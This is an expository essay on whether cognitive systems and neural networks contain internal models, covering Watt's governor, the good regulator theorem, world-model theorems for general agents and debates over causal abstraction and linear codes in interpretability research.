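In 1979 Gibson called the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal "affordances". A stair affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby who can't yet crawl. His followers disagree about whether affordances are dispositions of objects or relations between animals and their surroundings. On either view, an animal that perceives an affordance can act on it without a chain of inferences.

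Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to robots. Rolla's *Do babies represent?* quotes his remark that in very simple intelligence, explicit models of the world "simply get in the way". Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting drink cans. It stopped when it had lined itself up with a can. The arm's controller checked whether the wheels had stopped and, if so, began to reach, without any message from the part that steered the wheels. The hand closed on anything that came between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that someone handed to it. The stationary wheels and the object in the hand took the place of internal records that a can had been found and reached.

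Brooks rejected the traditional AI scheme, with its objective inventory of the world's objects and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". People often take him to have rejected all representation, a criticism he called invalid in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey that borrows the title of his best-known paper.

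Herbert's cans were in front of it, but planning, remembering and inferring concern things that may be absent, which makes them harder for anti-representationalists to explain. Rolla discusses an experiment in which babies aged three and a half months watched a toy carrot slide behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short carrot would pass below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it. When a tall carrot failed to appear, the babies looked for longer. Many psychologists conclude that the babies had an internal model of the hidden carrot. Rolla objects that this assumes responses to staged, abnormal events have the same explanation as responses to normal ones, and he attributes the surprise to bodily habits and unfulfilled anticipation. But the babies' anticipation depended on the height of a carrot they could no longer see, so something in them must have preserved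 a trace of it. Rolla can deny that the trace has content, but the environment alone doesn't explain the babies' behaviour.

### The steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder's 1995 argument for a dynamical view of the mind relies on a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve that admits steam. The engine then slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

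When the spindle turns steadily at *ω* radians per second, arms of length *l* settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω*²) and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Half-metre arms settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and about 60° when it turns 60 times a minute.

An engineer could also solve the problem in steps: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and repeat. Such a device would have states that stand for the speed and the error. Watt's governor doesn't follow these steps, and van Gelder denied that the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled. Until then, each continuously changes the other. Van Gelder thought cognition might work like this too. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998)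 quotes a passage in which he and Robert Port describe the cognitive system as the nervous system, body and environment together.

Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed to the valve, which responds to it. This persuaded at least one admirer of van Gelder's argument to reconsider part of it, in the 2015 blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*. The angle can even be wrong in a sense, since a rusty hinge would hold the arms too low and let in too much steam. But the gun's firing pin also satisfied conditions of this kind, and nobody needs the word "represents" to understand the gun or the governor, whose behaviour is fully explained by the equation and the linkage.

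In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) apply active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, to the governor of a steam engine. They write down a predictive model of the engine for the governor, so that the governor's movements count as perception and action. They conclude that this model is only an implicit description for an observer, and add that if virtually any system can be described this way, the theory may explain little about cognition in particular.

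### What surrounds a language model

The text a language model receives is the nearest thing it has to an environment. Each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can write down a result and use it later. A model that multiplies 47 by 36 in writing can produce 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two results from the text, without having to keep 1,410 in a separate memory. CodeLlama seems to use its prompt in this way, since it gathered the contents of a box only when the prompt contained a question about that box.

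Tools and files extend the environment further. A model working as a programming agent can reopen a file before changing it, which is safer than relying on an old copy if other people are editing the file too. Oren Etzioni anticipated this setting in the 1990s. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, he argued that AI researchers could study agents in real environments without robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too.

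Ecological psychologists have reasons to resist the comparison. Anthony Chemero argued in 2023 that language models differ from human cognition because they are not embodied. Affordances depend on what an animal's body can do, whereas a model can act on an open file only because engineers have connected it to an editing command. Still, a system doesn't need a body to rely on its surroundings instead of its memory. If a model can look up a piece of information, its success is weak evidence that it stores that information internally.

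Othello-GPT is a harder case because no token in its input gives a disc's current colour. A follower of Gibson can reply that the moves together determine the colour of every disc, so the information is in the input, spread over many moves, just as information about when a ball will arrive is spread over a changing image. But the editing experiments identified a state between the moves and the prediction, and the prediction depends on it. The network does pick up information from its input, but that description leaves out the state through which it does so.

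### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known argument that good control requires a model is Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, though people dispute whether it shows what its title says. Conant and Ashby also concluded that the brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

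In their setting, a system is in some state *s*, a regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator does well if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by the entropy

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. This measure ignores whether the outcome is a good one, so a heater that kept a room at exactly 50°C would be a perfect regulator.

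Suppose that on hot days a greenhouse controller sometimes opens the vents, which brings the temperature to 20°C, and sometimes lowers the blinds, which brings it to 22°C. Over the year, the temperature is 20°C 60% of the time and 22°C the other 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the controller uses the vents more often, so that the split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, so the original controller was not optimal. The same reasoning applies whenever a regulator responds to one state in ways that lead to different outcomes. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a state only if the alternatives have the same result, as when two vents work equally well. Removing this variation leaves one response for each state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

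Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. They call such a regulator a model of the system. They admit that other optimal regulators may not be models, but say that these are all unnecessarily complex. The "every" in their title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", is therefore wrong even by their own definition of a model.

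The definition is also very weak. If leaving the vents shut suits every kind of weather, then *h* gives the same response to every state, and the shut vents count as a model of the weather. Another problem, which Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is that the proof gives the regulator the system's state directly. A regulator could copy that state to its output and count as a model without having worked anything out.

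Wentworth's repair uses a regulator that receives information in two rounds. A hotel porter, for example, reads a long traffic report in the morning and may keep only a short note. Later, guests ask for the best way to the airport, the station or the coast. The porter must always give the best possible answer, and the note must contain no more information than necessary. If the possible questions are varied enough, the note must preserve exactly the information in the report that bears on the state of the roads. This means it must be equivalent to the probabilities that the report supports for each possible state of the roads, though the porter can write them in any code.

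This is a much better argument for an internal model, because the note physically exists and the answers depend on it. But the argument applies only if the porter can't consult the report again. That condition does not fully hold for a language model, which can draw on its activations for every earlier word in its prompt. CodeLlama's failure to keep a full record of the boxes is what one would expect if information stays accessible until a question arrives.

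### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current state and can get from any state to any other. Taking an action *a* in a state *s* leads to another state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). They use "world model" to mean an approximation of these transition probabilities, which is the simulator sense of the term. They distinguish it from a representation of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board.

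The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the hall, then open the door, then return to the charging point", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

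An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities behind them. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. With its first action, the robot commits to the door opening either at most *r* times in ten pushes or more than *r* times, and it achieves its goal if that happens. When *r* is 6, more than six openings has a 65% chance, so an optimal robot chooses that. When *r* is 7, at most seven openings has a 62% chance, so the robot switches. An observer who doesn't know how sticky the door is can infer from the switch that it opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to about 69.4% to 70.4%.

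More pushes make a deeper goal, so the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent masters deeper goals. For agents that fall short of the optimum, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a transition probability *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For the sticky door, with *δ* = 0.2 and depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so up to depth 1,001, also reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent that has even modest success on very long tasks must therefore respond to the probabilities quite precisely. The bound is less informative about rare events. If an event has probability 0.001, then with *δ* = 0.2 and depth 101 the bound allows an error of about 0.005, five times the true probability.

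The result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. A robot that has to open the door with a single action needs to know only that pushing works more often than kicking. It would push whether pushing works 70% of the time and kicking 20%, or pushing 90% and kicking 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy.

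They also tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their *δ* is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" succeeds half the time, because exactly one of the two will happen. That is at least half of the best possible success rate, but an observer learns nothing about the door from the agent's choices. With *δ* below one half, the agent must at least lean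 towards the likelier alternative when the difference in probability is large, and the observer can use the point at which its preference changes.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose the robot must choose between making the door open three times in a row and making it fail once. The sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, so the chance of three openings is about 34% (0.7³) and the chance of a failure is 30%. The robot therefore chooses the openings. If it needs four openings in a row, the chance falls to 24%, and it chooses the failure. These two choices show that the door opens on between 68% and 72% of pushes.

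The theorem extends to agents with incomplete observations, even if every state looks the same and the agent can't tell where it is. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door, and if there is no time limit, random wandering is as good as any other strategy for these goals. The robot needs knowledge only for the first step, when it commits to one side of the bet. Cifuentes points out that it can then achieve the goal without ever finding out. He adds that the result may fail if slow success counts for less, and that it does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the real states. A blind robot can satisfy a goal about its own unchanging observations without knowing anything about doors.

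Language models receive only part of the world through text, so the extension matters for them. It shows that an agent that bets well on hidden events must be sensitive to their probabilities. This falls short of showing that the agent must form a picture of the hidden part of the world, because whoever sets the goals has already divided the world into states and defined the goals in terms of those states.

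### A thermostat, a doorstop and an observer

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not cover simple devices such as the governor, which cannot be given new goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that applies to any system, simple or complex, that keeps some condition within bounds. However, its conclusion about what is inside the system is weaker.

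They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The environment's state changes in response and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's next state depends on that reading and its previous state. An observer specifies a "good set" of combined states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a non-empty set of combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

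A thermostat shows how this works. The room can be at 16, 19, 22, 25 or 28°C, and the thermostat has two states, *heating* and *resting*. In each step the room warms by 3°C if the heater is on and cools by 3°C if it is off, but never goes below 16°C or above 28°C. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "fine" at 22°C and "hot" at 25°C or above. A cold reading puts the thermostat into *heating*, a hot reading puts it into *resting*, and a fine reading leaves its state unchanged.

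Let the good set contain every combination in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. If the thermostat starts in *heating* at 19°C, the room warms to 22°C and then 25°C, the thermostat switches to *resting*, and the room cools to 22°C and then 19°C, where the cycle starts again. The regulating set therefore has four members: *heating* at 19°C, *heating* at 22°C, *resting* at 25°C and *resting* at 22°C.

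Virgo and colleagues now define a belief map. For each state of the agent, it lists the states of the environment that occur with it in the regulating set. The thermostat in *heating* "believes" that the room is at 19°C or 22°C, and in *resting* it "believes" that the room is at 22°C or 25°C. These attributed beliefs also change as a careful reasoner's would:

| State and attributed belief | Possible temperatures after the step | Reading | Temperatures the reading leaves open | New state and attributed belief |
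|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating: 19 or 22°C | 22 or 25°C | Fine | 22°C | Heating: 19 or 22°C |
| Heating: 19 or 22°C | 22 or 25°C | Hot | 25°C | Resting: 22 or 25°C |
| Resting: 22 or 25°C | 19 or 22°C | Fine | 22°C | Resting: 22 or 25°C |
| Resting: 22 or 25°C | 19 or 22°C | Cold | 19°C | Heating: 19 or 22°C |

In every row, the new belief includes the temperature that the reading did not rule out and one other. Virgo and colleagues permit the extra temperature because a reasoner may forget details that no longer matter. They prove that whenever an agent has a regulating set, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, and according to which it is always meeting its goal.

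The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief map assigns it one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in a position where the doorstop will hold it. The door and its surroundings may be complicated, but the model attributed to the doorstop is trivial because it doesn't depend on what the doorstop is doing. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in. The beliefs attributed to the detective change with each discovery and would reflect real knowledge of the case. The thermostat has two different attributed beliefs, but it is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

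Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success (which also attributes a norm to the regulator), and which regulating set to use. Suppose another observer of the thermostat cares only that the room never gets hotter than 25°C, and uses the largest regulating set that this allows. On this interpretation, the thermostat in its *resting* state believes that the room is at 16, 19, 22 or 25°C. If someone opens a window and the temperature suddenly drops to 16°C while the thermostat is resting, its belief is false according to the original observer and true according to the new one, even though the thermostat is the same in both interpretations.

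The choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the machines' behaviour rules out many of them. An observer who wants the room to stay at or below 25°C can't consistently say that the thermostat in *heating* believes the room is at 25°C, because the next step would take the room to 28°C. Virgo and colleagues therefore regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system. They also mention ways to reduce the observer's role, such as following enactivists in treating an organism's continued existence as its goal. They say their approach is closer to dynamical systems theory than to traditional computational theories, because the model comes from the dynamics and doesn't have to explain them.

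### A recoverable model and an internal one

Richens and colleagues infer that any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations. The theorem doesn't support this inference if encoding a world model means having an internal state that stands for each probability. A policy covers the agent's responses to every goal, but the agent pursues only one goal on any one occasion. The observer had to combine choices from several occasions to recover the door's 70%. The activations on each occasion might have contained only enough information to select the right action, without representing the probability itself.

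A robot could choose each action by looking it up in an enormous table with an entry for every goal and every stage of progress towards it. If the entries are right, the robot satisfies the regret bound, and the procedure recovers accurate transition probabilities from its choices. But no entry records how often the door opens. That information is spread across entries that do not affect one another, so no single change to the table would make the robot act as if the door had become stickier. The theorem does not limit how complicated the mapping from a system's internals to the recovered model can be, and without a limit, it is far too easy to find a model in almost anything.

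Richens and colleagues come close to saying this. They say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also say they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Defenders of internal models can reply that no real system could store the table, since Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network that stored one number for the door and could do some arithmetic would get every bet about the door right. Limited memory and training on varied tasks both favour such compact solutions. This argument gives a good reason to expect an internal model in very capable agents, and Wentworth's theorem makes part of it precise. But the argument relies on facts about storage and learning that are not in Richens and colleagues' theorem, and a network could still use many partial shortcuts instead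 of one compact model.

Researchers can test this by intervening on the network. If it stores how often the door opens and uses that value, then changing the value should alter its bets about ten pushes, its bets about four openings in a row and its decision to take another route. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edit already assumes that it has a causal world model. The warning applies to anyone who takes the adaptation for granted, but the Othello researchers tested for it and found that single-layer networks did not adapt sensibly.

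The theorems limit what an anti-representationalist can say about capable agents. The governor does one job very well without a separate model, but that doesn't show that a system could pursue thousands of unfamiliar, many-step goals without being sensitive to the likely effects of its actions. Richens and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Brooks's slogan if the slogan means that an agent can look at the world instead of keeping a record of its current state, because the agent in the theorem sees the current state at every step. But if the slogan means that an agent can do without any knowledge of how its actions change the world, the theorem refutes it for agents that meet the regret bound.

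Hutto and Myin could accept this sensitivity and still deny that it involves content, as they do for the toad. They would have to concede that the sensitivity is much richer than a toad's, but a proof about which actions an agent chooses can't show that anything inside the agent is true or false.

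## Whether representation claims are trivial

An observer who is free to choose how to interpret a system can find a model of almost anything in it. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary object carries out every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that is always in one of a fixed number of states.

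Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through the physical states *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄, one per second, and a traffic light's program goes red, green, amber, red. Someone who maps *r*₁ and *r*₄ to red, *r*₂ to green and *r*₃ to amber can say that the rock has run the program. A mapping like this can be made for any program if the rock is never in exactly the same state twice.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, such as when a pedestrian presses the button. The rock has nothing that corresponds to the button. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses David Chalmers's strict version of this reply, which requires the parts of a physical system to affect one another as the parts of the program do. Interpretability researchers can check such requirements directly,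 because they can change any part of a network and run it again. But they still have to choose a mapping from activations to the program's variables, and if that choice is too unrestricted, the claim that the network implements the program could again be trivial.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The question of whether representation claims are trivial first arose with probes, because a complicated probe may learn the task on its own. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. If the real task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

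Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes both label 97% of words correctly but score 70% and 93% on the control task, their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The second probe does almost as well with made-up labels, so its 97% is poor evidence about how the network organises words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with hidden layers. The Othello researchers' comparison with an untrained network served a similar purpose.

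Control tasks expose a probe that memorises, but they don't determine how complex a probe may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers never settled this question. Many turned instead to interventions, which seemed to avoid the question by testing what the network uses. The paper argues that interventions have the same weakness.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

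Their target is causal abstraction, a precise version of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. The researcher treats the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. To test the claim, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input, replaces one variable's value with the value it has on a second input, and makes the corresponding swap in the network. If the outputs agree for every such swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the outputs agree.

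In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, the network completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" comes next, the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Changing this variable from "second" to "first" makes the algorithm answer "Kristi". The network passes the test if the corresponding change inside the network makes it answer "Kristi".

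The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first applies a reversible function *φ* to a layer's activations, which turns *n* numbers into *n* others, and assigns a separate group of the new numbers to each variable. Some may be left unused. To swap a variable, the researcher replaces its group with the values from the second input and converts the result back to activations with *φ*⁻¹. An algorithm is a distributed abstraction of a network if, for some *φ* and some grouping, every swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

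For the lamp network in the first section, one map that works is *φ*(*a*₁, *a*₂) = (*a*₁ − *a*₂, *a*₁ + *a*₂). A story with the light on gives (3, 1), which *φ* turns into (2, 4). A story with the light off gives (3, 5), which becomes (−2, 8). Replacing the 2 in (2, 4) with −2 gives (−2, 4), and *φ*⁻¹ turns this into (1, 3), a pattern that occurs when the light is off. This *φ* is linear because it only rotates and stretches the space.

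Sutter and colleagues prove that if *φ* can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The swapped values must also be ones that actual inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
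- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these reasonable. They prove, for example, that language models with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if one ignores rounding.

If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations identify the input as a serial number would. An unlimited *φ* can then work like a huge table that lists the value of each of the algorithm's variables next to each serial number. After a swap, *φ*⁻¹ can return whichever activations make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The match with the algorithm comes from the table, much as the rock's match comes from the mapping of *r*₁ to "red". Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and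 their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data.

Their experiments show that people can learn some of these mappings in practice. In the equality task, a small network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. When *φ* was linear, intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer for algorithms that compare the pairs. With a non-linear *φ*, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop may not show where the network does the computation. The most complex mappings reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

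The experiment on sentences about giving used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but with a non-linear *φ*, the algorithm matched models of every size, and the match was 100% for models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights has not learned to identify who received the object, so the mapping must have learned to steer the network's output towards the right names.

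Simpler mappings became sufficient as the largest model trained. An eight-layer *φ* worked almost perfectly from the start, while mappings with one or two layers reached that level only later. The accuracy of a linear *φ* roughly followed the model's own and came close to that level only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no principled rule for weighing a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. Even the linear mapping sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

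In a more revealing check, the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the mapping's training data, and intervention accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned to produce particular names instead of finding a variable for who gives and who receives.

These results are a bigger problem for some interpretability experiments than for others. Sutter and colleagues trained *φ* on the outputs they wanted after each swap. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce the moves predicted after an edit, so the success of the edits is additional evidence. The later edits also used fixed linear directions, which leave little room for a hidden lookup table.

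### Two circuits for one task

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem matches to it. Their reason is that the mapping would in principle let someone control the network in all the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim about which algorithm a network implements is explanatory.

Their example is the equality task, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees, say, two diamonds and then two smiling faces. Let *L* be whether the first pair matches and *R* whether the second does. One circuit computes *L* and *R* separately, then answers yes if *L* and *R* agree.

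Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand that implements this circuit in a straightforward way. Two of its neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) from the first two inputs. Both neurons are zero if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two neurons are therefore equal exactly when the first pair matches, and together they serve as *L*. Another two neurons serve as *R*.

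A second circuit computes *L* in the same way but does nothing with it. It computes its answer, *D*, from all four items in a single step. No part of it compares the second pair, but an observer can define *R* as whether *L* and *D* agree:

| First pair | Second pair | *L* | *D*, the answer | Do *L* and *D* agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same | Different | Yes | No | No |
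| Different | Same | No | No | Yes |
| Different | Different | No | Yes | No |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches, so under this mapping the second circuit contains *R*. The mapping is reversible, and Geiger and colleagues show that it also preserves the effects of interventions, but only if peculiar interventions are allowed. Suppose both pairs match. In the first circuit, changing *L* to "no" changes the answer from yes to no. In the second, changing *L* alone has no effect, because nothing depends on it. To get the same result, the researcher must also replace the rule for *D* with one that ignores the first pair and answers yes when the second pair differs.

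Geiger and colleagues see no reason to object to that mapping if the only goal is to control the circuit on these inputs. But researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried. Suppose each circuit has learned its comparisons as tables, with ten symbols and so 100 possible first pairs. Two new symbols, an up arrow and a down arrow, now appear in the second pair. The first circuit needs only four new entries for *R*, one for each combination of arrows, and its last step works as before. The second needs 400 new entries for *D*, because each combination of arrows can follow any of the 100 first pairs. Someone who explained the second circuit's success by saying it represents whether the second pair matches would expect it to adapt much faster than it does.

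The two circuits also respond differently to further training. Suppose each circuit is trained to treat a smile and a grin as the same expression, using only examples in which the first pair matches. In the first circuit, this training changes *R*, so the change also applies to examples in which the first pair differs. In the second, *D* may change only for the trained examples.

Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that a good claim about representation should help predict what a model will do. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to locate variables in language models and found that the mappings helped predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, if the task is to tell whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant could give the prices in Turkish lira. By this standard, the mapping that failed on new names explained Pythia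 poorly, even though it had matched the old ones.

The standard also affects what counts as misrepresentation. Suppose a network behaves like the first circuit except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces, but a more complicated algorithm with the exception written into it would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, now applied to algorithms. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring a less accurate algorithm. We might prefer it because it is simpler and predicts more, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason seems stronger because it depends on the system instead of on the person explaining it.

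### Content as a gloss and patterns as real

If a claim about representation is good because it helps someone predict, perhaps content is only an explanatory gloss, as Frances Egan holds. On her account, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. The first circuit computes the same function whether its inputs stand for shapes, faces or prices.

Egan's view doesn't solve the problem Sutter and colleagues raise, though. Their theorem is about which variables a network contains, and it holds whether or not anyone assigns those variables content. Egan is a realist about vehicles, so she has to rule out the odd mappings as much as anyone who believes in content.

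Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a way to judge whether a representation claim is trivial. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even with some errors. Take a row of 1,000 dots that alternate between black and white, except for ten dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 1,000 bits. Specifying which ten dots are wrong takes about 78 bits, plus a few to say that the rest alternate. The alternating pattern is therefore real, although the row doesn't follow it exactly.

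Searle's wall fails this test. The mapping from molecules to WordStar has to spell out every step of the program separately, so it neither shortens the description nor helps predict the next step. Othello-GPT passes easily. One could predict its moves by doing all the arithmetic with its weights, but it is much quicker to assume that it keeps track of the discs and favours legal moves. For the version trained on random games, this assumption almost never fails. Two observers might still choose different patterns, one simpler and one more accurate. Dennett saw no need to suppose that some further fact makes one of them right.

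A deflationist of this kind concedes a good deal to the enactivists. Like Gonçalves's proposal, the deflationary view removes the need to solve the hard problem of content for networks, because the content comes from the explanation. The deflationist also gives up the idea that each state has a single correct content that researchers could discover.

What remains is enough for most of interpretability. The vehicles are real and have measurable effects, and claims about them can be false. For example, the claim that the single-layer Othello networks used their information about the board is false, whatever the purpose of making it. A radical enactivist may ask why such claims need the word "content", since the prediction depends on the vehicles and how they correspond to the board. The best answer is still the practical one, that calling an edited state a false record of the board lets researchers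 predict many specific illegal moves at once.

The view is harder to defend if it covers all minds. Explanations can be true or false, so they have content too. If the contents of a network's states depend on researchers' explanations, the contents of the researchers' own thoughts must either come from somewhere else or depend on further explanations, and so on. Hutto and Myin avoid this regress by allowing that people who share a language have thoughts with content. A deflationist about networks can do the same, but must then accept Hutto and Myin's unfinished account of where such content comes from or find another.

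### Whether some mappings are native to the network

Besides predictive success, the way a network computes may be a reason to prefer some mappings over others. Geiger and colleagues expect a mapping to predict well if its vehicles are "native to how the system works". The most popular candidates are linear directions. Each layer of a network begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, so the next layer can read a direction in one step. In a network trained on the equality task, Geiger's team could not find the variables in separate groups of neurons but found them after rotating the activation space. Much other work on language models, from arithmetic to the recall of facts, also relies on linear mappings.

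Networks can use other codes. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat it. Some of them stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. If the first, second and third positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then the sequence A, B, A puts 1.01 along the direction for A and 0.1 along the direction for B. Finding out whether the third symbol is A requires reading the second decimal place of the first number. No linear probe can read that digit, because it switches back and forth between 0 and 1 as the number increases.

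Researchers disagree about whether large language models contain non-linear codes, partly because they use "linear" in different ways. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. Sutter and colleagues count this work as evidence of non-linear coding. Geiger and colleagues count it as linear with more than one dimension, because a linear mapping can pick out the plane that contains the circle. They also say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread makes a similar distinction. According to the note, most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but truly non-linear features would force researchers to start over.

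Individual neurons are an even stricter choice, since they involve no rotation. There is some reason to single them out, because many layers apply a simple non-linear function to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 90 degrees to (1, 3), applying the same function and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead, so the choice of axes affects the calculation in these layers. It matters much less in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results.

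For years, most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons, and unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

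In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish this view, rejected it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early examples. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report. Cammarata thinks that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which the sequence "iy" doesn't appear. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

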